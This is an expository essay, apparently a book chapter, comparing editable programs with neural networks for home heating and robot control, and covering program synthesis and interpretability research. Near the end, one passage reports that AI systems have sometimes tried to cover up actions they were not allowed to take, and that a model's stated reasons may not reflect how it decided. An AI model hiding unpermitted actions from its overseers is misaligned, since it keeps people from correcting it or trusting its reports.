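A black-and-white picture 200 pixels wide and 200 high consists of 40,000 brightness readings. If the baby rolls over or someone draws the curtains, thousands of readings change but the answer stays the same. So a threshold on any single reading isn't useful, as a threshold on temperature is. A test such as "there is a head" would help, but writing that test poses the same problem. A neural network can find the answer by combining many weak clues, most of which have no name. That is probably why the digit classifier that GPT-6 Astra wrote without training examples did so much worse than a trained network.

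Most conceivable behaviours have no short program in any language. The heating controller with 82 possible situations could follow 2⁸² different patterns of heating. There are fewer than 2⁴¹ programs of up to 40 bits, so they cover at most one pattern in 2⁴¹, or about one in two trillion. The patterns people want have regularities, and some of these patterns can be written as short programs. "Heat below 19" is short because one regularity explains every case. Recognising a baby takes a longer program because it depends on many small regularities instead of a few large ones. Adding a ready-made "baby in the cot" test to the language shortens a rule that uses it, but moves the complexity into the test.

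Open-ended language has the same problem. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, trained a special kind of network that a computer can convert into Python. One task was to label the people, places and organisations in news articles. The program sorts its 10,000 words into groups. One group contains "German", "television", "Foreign" and "newspaper", and another contains "at", "In", "Saturday" and "match". A reader can look up any word and follow how its group affects the label, but would struggle to name the groups. The program scored 76.1 out of 100, compared with 70.5 for an ordinary network and 66.2 for giving each word its most common label. It worked, but its tests have no obvious meaning, and the task is much narrower than answering a letter.

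Small programs can handle only part of motor control. A short formula can steer a car or move an arm to a known position. Handling objects is harder, because the right grip depends on weight, friction and shape, and a robot can seldom measure all three. Chen and colleagues, who built the ARCHITECT system for correcting robot programs in words, give "close the gripper slowly so the baseball doesn't slip" as an example of useful advice. But the right speed is different for a baseball, an egg and a wet glass, and a program that lists a speed for every object will never be complete.

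### A robot that inspects blocks

The usual compromise is a readable program that makes the decisions and calls neural networks for perception or physical skills. *From explanation to synthesis* (Burke, Penkov and Ramamoorthy, 2019) describes building such a program from a single demonstration. The task was for a robot to point its arm at four coloured blocks in a fixed order, and reverse direction whenever it reached a toy duck.

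Their method assumes that the arm always moves towards some goal, more slowly as it gets closer:

```
speed of a joint = gain × (goal angle − current angle)
```

With a gain of 0.5 per second, a joint that is 40 degrees from its goal turns at 20 degrees per second, and at 10 degrees per second when it is halfway there. The recording contains the angles and speeds, and the method infers the goals and gains from them. At each moment it tries many guesses and favours those that best explain the movement. To avoid guessing goals in empty space, Burke and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the arm's movement from camera images, then checked which parts of the image affected the prediction most. These were usually the objects on the table, so the method looked for goals there.

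The result was a long list of goals with only five different entries. A search for repeated and reversed sequences turned the list into a short program. With the goal at the turning points labelled as the duck, it amounts to this:

```
repeat 6 times:
    visit blocks 2, 1, 4, 0, then the duck
    visit blocks 0, 4, 1, 2, then the duck
visit blocks 2, 1, 4, 0, then the duck
```

An operator can change the order of the blocks or the number of rounds by editing this text. They can also see in it two things the method missed. The program that produced the demonstration ran for ever, but this one stops after six rounds because the recording did. It also has no line that tests for the duck, and the reversal is written in as part of the order.

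Each number in the program refers to a goal, and another neural network locates that goal. The network receives a camera image and the goal's number, and returns the joint angles that would bring the arm to that goal. Burke and colleagues trained it on 3,200 artificial images, made by cutting out the objects and pasting them in new places. When they rearranged the real blocks, the robot still visited them in the original order. The network that predicted movements directly failed, but it had no memory, so it couldn't have kept track of the direction anyway.

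The choice of primitives mattered just as much in a second task, where the robot moved blocks from one tower to another. A person would describe this as a loop, "take the top block and put it on the other tower". The method instead found a sequence of 15 separate goals, because placing a block at a different height counted as a different action. The program is readable, but someone who wanted a taller tower would have to add every new position.

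ARCHITECT follows the same plan with parts from 2026. Its programs can call a vision model that finds an object from a description, a model that proposes ways to grip it, and a planner that moves the arm without collisions. Nobody has to train a new network for each object. Chen and colleagues compared it with π0.5, the large network that turns images and instructions directly into movements. The table shows successes in ten attempts for six of their eight tasks:

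| Task | ARCHITECT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Put a block in a basket | 7 | 10 |
| Put a banana on a plate | 8 | 9 |
| Put a baseball in a bucket | 10 | 2 |
| Close a drawer | 9 | 0 |
| Fold a cloth | 8 | 0 |
| Retrieve a banana from under a cloth | 8 | 0 |

The network, π0.5, did better on two simple tasks, and the program did better on those with more steps or unusual movements. But an expert had corrected the program up to five times per task, while π0.5 was not corrected. The comparison favours a system designed so that people can correct it easily, but it doesn't show that programs are better at handling objects.

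### When the neural part is wrong

Editing the program works well when the network's output is right but the program uses it badly. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of programs that act in the physical world, gives an invented example. A robot tries to lift a coffee pot by its handle and misses. The vision model has outlined the pot correctly, but the program aims at the centre of the outline. Changing the target to the handle solves the problem.

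An edit can also make a program depend less on a weak network. ARCHITECT sometimes misjudged distances and let go of an object too far above a surface. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, a participant told the robot to "keep moving down until the pasta box is touching the shelf". A program that does this doesn't need an accurate estimate of the shelf's height.

Suppose the resident's controller uses a living-room camera to decide whether someone is home, and it fails to detect her when she lies under a blanket. She could have the heating stay on for two hours after the camera last detected someone. That would keep her warm for longer under the blanket, but it would also heat the empty house for two hours after everyone leaves. She could instead lower the confidence the network needs to report a person, but it might then report the dog as one.

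None of these edits teaches the network what a person under a blanket looks like. If the network f gives the same output for two pictures and all other readings are equal, then any program P that sees only this output must treat them alike:

```
if f(blanket) = f(empty sofa)
then P(f(blanket)) = P(f(empty sofa))
```

To separate the two cases, she needs either a better network or another source of information, such as her phone's location. Retraining the network again risks causing new faults elsewhere, but a network that only reports whether someone is home is easier to test. It is also easier to replace, because the rest of the program can stay the same.

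When a program calls many networks in turn, the chances of failure compound, and *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) notes that such programs usually accept the output of their perception tools without checking it. If each of ten steps works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole task works only 60% of the time. An edit can help by making the program check each step and retry it once if the check finds a failure. If the check catches 77% of failures, false alarms do no harm and a retry is as likely to work as a first attempt, the task succeeds 87% of the time. Retrying doesn't help if the network makes the same mistake every time.

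Checking whether a robot has succeeded often needs a neural network as well. Li and colleagues cite a test of 13 systems that judge this from images. The best had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77. Guessing would give 0.5.

Someone also has to notice a fault before correcting it. The model that proposes grips for ARCHITECT was unreliable, but a poor method sometimes happened to work. Participants then saw nothing to correct, so the system had no advice to use when the grip failed later. Recording what each network received and returned helps. ASPIRE, one of the systems in Li and colleagues' survey, keeps images from before and after every call to a network. Together with a library of earlier repairs, this record raised its average success on a set of robot tasks from 14% to 62%.

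### Can a program be recovered from a trained network?

If a network has learned a simple rule, researchers might be able to recover that rule from its weights. Recovery means finding the calculation the network performs, whereas distillation only requires a program that imitates the network's behaviour. Recovery has worked for small networks on exact tasks.

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, extracted Python programs from recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a memory. They first looked for the smallest network that could do each task perfectly, then recorded the contents of its memory. For a network that added binary numbers, the recorded values fell into four tight clusters. Four clusters can stand for two bits, and the system searched for the shortest formulas that updated those bits correctly. If c and d are the next digits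 of the two numbers, it found

```
new digit = 1 if an odd number of (carry, c, d) are 1, otherwise 0
new carry = 1 if at least two of (carry, c, d) are 1, otherwise 0
```

This is the method of adding and carrying that children learn at school, in binary.

The system recovered a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had already dropped tasks that the networks couldn't learn, so in the other 30 cases the network had learned the task but the system couldn't extract a correct program. Some of these networks had noisy memories that didn't form neat clusters. Others, such as those that found the most common number in a list, used continuous quantities where the system expected whole numbers. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 of the 62 tasks from examples alone, but failed 13 of the 32 that the system solved. Current language models are far stronger, so this comparison is out of date.

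A program can reproduce a network's behaviour exactly and still be unreadable. One network added up its last five inputs. The first program made from it started with five variables set to 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0, and updated them with formulas such as −b + c + 190. After the system had simplified the network, the program just stored the last five numbers and added them. Both programs give the same answers, but only the second would be easy to change to add the last six numbers instead.

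Friedman and colleagues made it easier to recover a program from a network by restricting the network before training it. They used a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and forced each part to read named variables and write its result to a new one. The trained network can be converted to Python with no change in behaviour. It scored above 99% on five of seven tasks, such as reversing or sorting a short list. But the program for sorting up to eight items had about 300 lines, not counting a table of weights, and relied on tricks such as looking for a 1 near the start. On longer lists and larger vocabularies, the restricted networks were less accurate than ordinary ones, sometimes by 50 percentage points or more. Friedman and colleagues attribute this more to the training than to the restricted programming language, since they could write correct programs for many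 of the tasks by hand.

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, examined these programs more closely. One program, trained to replace each item in a list with the number of times it occurs, got every test case right. A verifier then found that it answered six for a list of seven 4s. The code counted seven, but its last step chose from a table of possible answers that stopped at six, because no training example had needed a seven.

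Reading the code revealed the cause. The missing answer needed its own column of weights, so Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained the whole network instead of editing a line of code. All five retrained versions were then correct on all 335,922 possible lists of up to seven items from six symbols. In a harder task, ranking items by how often they occur, a program also counted correctly but gave the count a weight that led to the wrong answer. It got 83% of individual items right but only 16% of complete lists.

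### From small networks to language models

Ordinary transformers can contain short programs too. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate a network into a language designed to match a transformer's operations, then remove every part that makes little difference to the network's answers. The translation of one network that found the most frequent letter in a string had 16,201,616 lines, but three were enough. They count how often each letter appears and use the counts directly as the scores for choosing the answer.

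Whether a network could be turned into a short program depended on what it had learned. Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They recovered short programs for all eight algorithmic tasks on which a network could handle the longer inputs, and for 9 of 14 similar formal-language tasks. They failed wherever the networks couldn't handle longer inputs. A network that has learned a general rule seems easier to turn into a program than one that relies on many special cases. However, they counted a program as a success if it matched the network on at least 90% of inputs. They think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, though it may contain some.

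Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, tried to write parts of language models as small programs. They studied attention heads, the components that determine which words the model draws on when processing each word, in models with up to three billion parameters. Another language model was given examples of a head's selections and wrote a Python function to reproduce them. Hayes and colleagues then replaced 30–40% of the heads in the running models with these functions, and the models did about as well as before on question-answering tests.

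This result is impressive in scale but weaker than it sounds. The functions replace only the choice of which words a head attends to, and leave the rest of its calculation in the network. Many of them just point to the first word. Hayes and colleagues also tried deleting the same heads. In TinyLlama, one of the three models, deletion did about as well as the programs for roughly the first third of the heads, so many of the heads that were easiest to explain contributed little. The programs had a clearer advantage over deletion once the replacements reached more important heads.

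Hayes and colleagues hope that researchers will eventually describe a whole language model in code. Two leading groups have moved away from goals of that kind. Lindsey explains that Anthropic's team now prioritises present-day safety work, such as monitoring models and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind. Both teams wanted to solve more immediate problems, so their decisions don't show whether a whole model can be described in code. But someone who wants an editable program today would do better to learn one from the start than to wait for a way to extract it from a large network.

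### Instructions in plain language

Many people who can't code already change what an AI system does by writing instructions for a language model. The resident could give her model a note: "Keep the house at 19 when we're in. Never let the pipes freeze. If we have guests, make it a bit warmer." The model would read the note and the sensors every few minutes and decide whether to turn on the heating. She could edit any sentence, and she could mention guests without anyone first adding a primitive for them. This is an advantage over a small program for requests that depend on the ordinary meanings of words.

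The disadvantage is that her note no longer determines the behaviour by itself. Li and colleagues exclude written skill documents from their definition of a program because an agent has to interpret them before anything runs. A program has a fixed meaning, so a computer can compare two versions or prove that a version always turns the heating on below 5 degrees. With the note, she can only try situations and see what the model does. If the supplier replaced the model, the heating might also change, even though the note had not.

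Written advice can help a robot succeed at a new task, but it doesn't guarantee success. In Chen and colleagues' study with six people, the robot never managed the second task on its first attempt when ARCHITECT's language model had no saved advice. With advice saved from the first task, the robot succeeded on its first attempt for four of the six.

Wording can matter a great deal when a network acts on an instruction directly. When Chen and colleagues rephrased the same request, π0.5 and its predecessor performed inconsistently, while ARCHITECT handled the changes well. The researchers moved the objects at the same time, so the wording may not explain all of the difference. The effect of wording is clearer with the cube that π0.5 kept dropping, because the robot succeeded much more often when the instruction spelled out that the cube belonged in the bowl too. Instructions can also be at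 fault. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of failed robot tasks in which about a quarter involved an instruction that left out a requirement, or a test that contradicted the instruction.

These results come from robots and don't give an error rate for a household note, where even a low rate could matter. If the model decides once a minute and follows the note 99.9% of the time, it still makes a wrong decision about 1.4 times a day. Scattered errors are harmless, because each affects only one minute of heating. But a model could also reach 99.9% while ignoring the frost instruction on every cold night when the house is empty, since such nights are rare. To detect this, someone would have to test the model in many different situations, including unusual ones, and with several wordings of the note.

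The reasons a model gives for a decision may not show how it made the decision. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and that AI systems have sometimes tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

The resident can keep the convenience of plain language without having a model interpret every rule all day. The model can translate her note into a program once, whenever she changes it, and she can test the result before it runs. If some part really does depend on understanding language, the program can call the model for that part only. Suppose she likes to send the controller messages such as "stuck at work, don't wait up":

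```
if temperature < 5: heat
else if the model reads tonight's message as "home late": do not heat
else if someone is home and temperature < 19: heat
otherwise: do not heat
```

The model may misread a message and leave her partner in a cold house. But the program's first line runs before the model's output can have any effect, so the program calls for heat below 5 degrees regardless of that output, and a solver can prove this.
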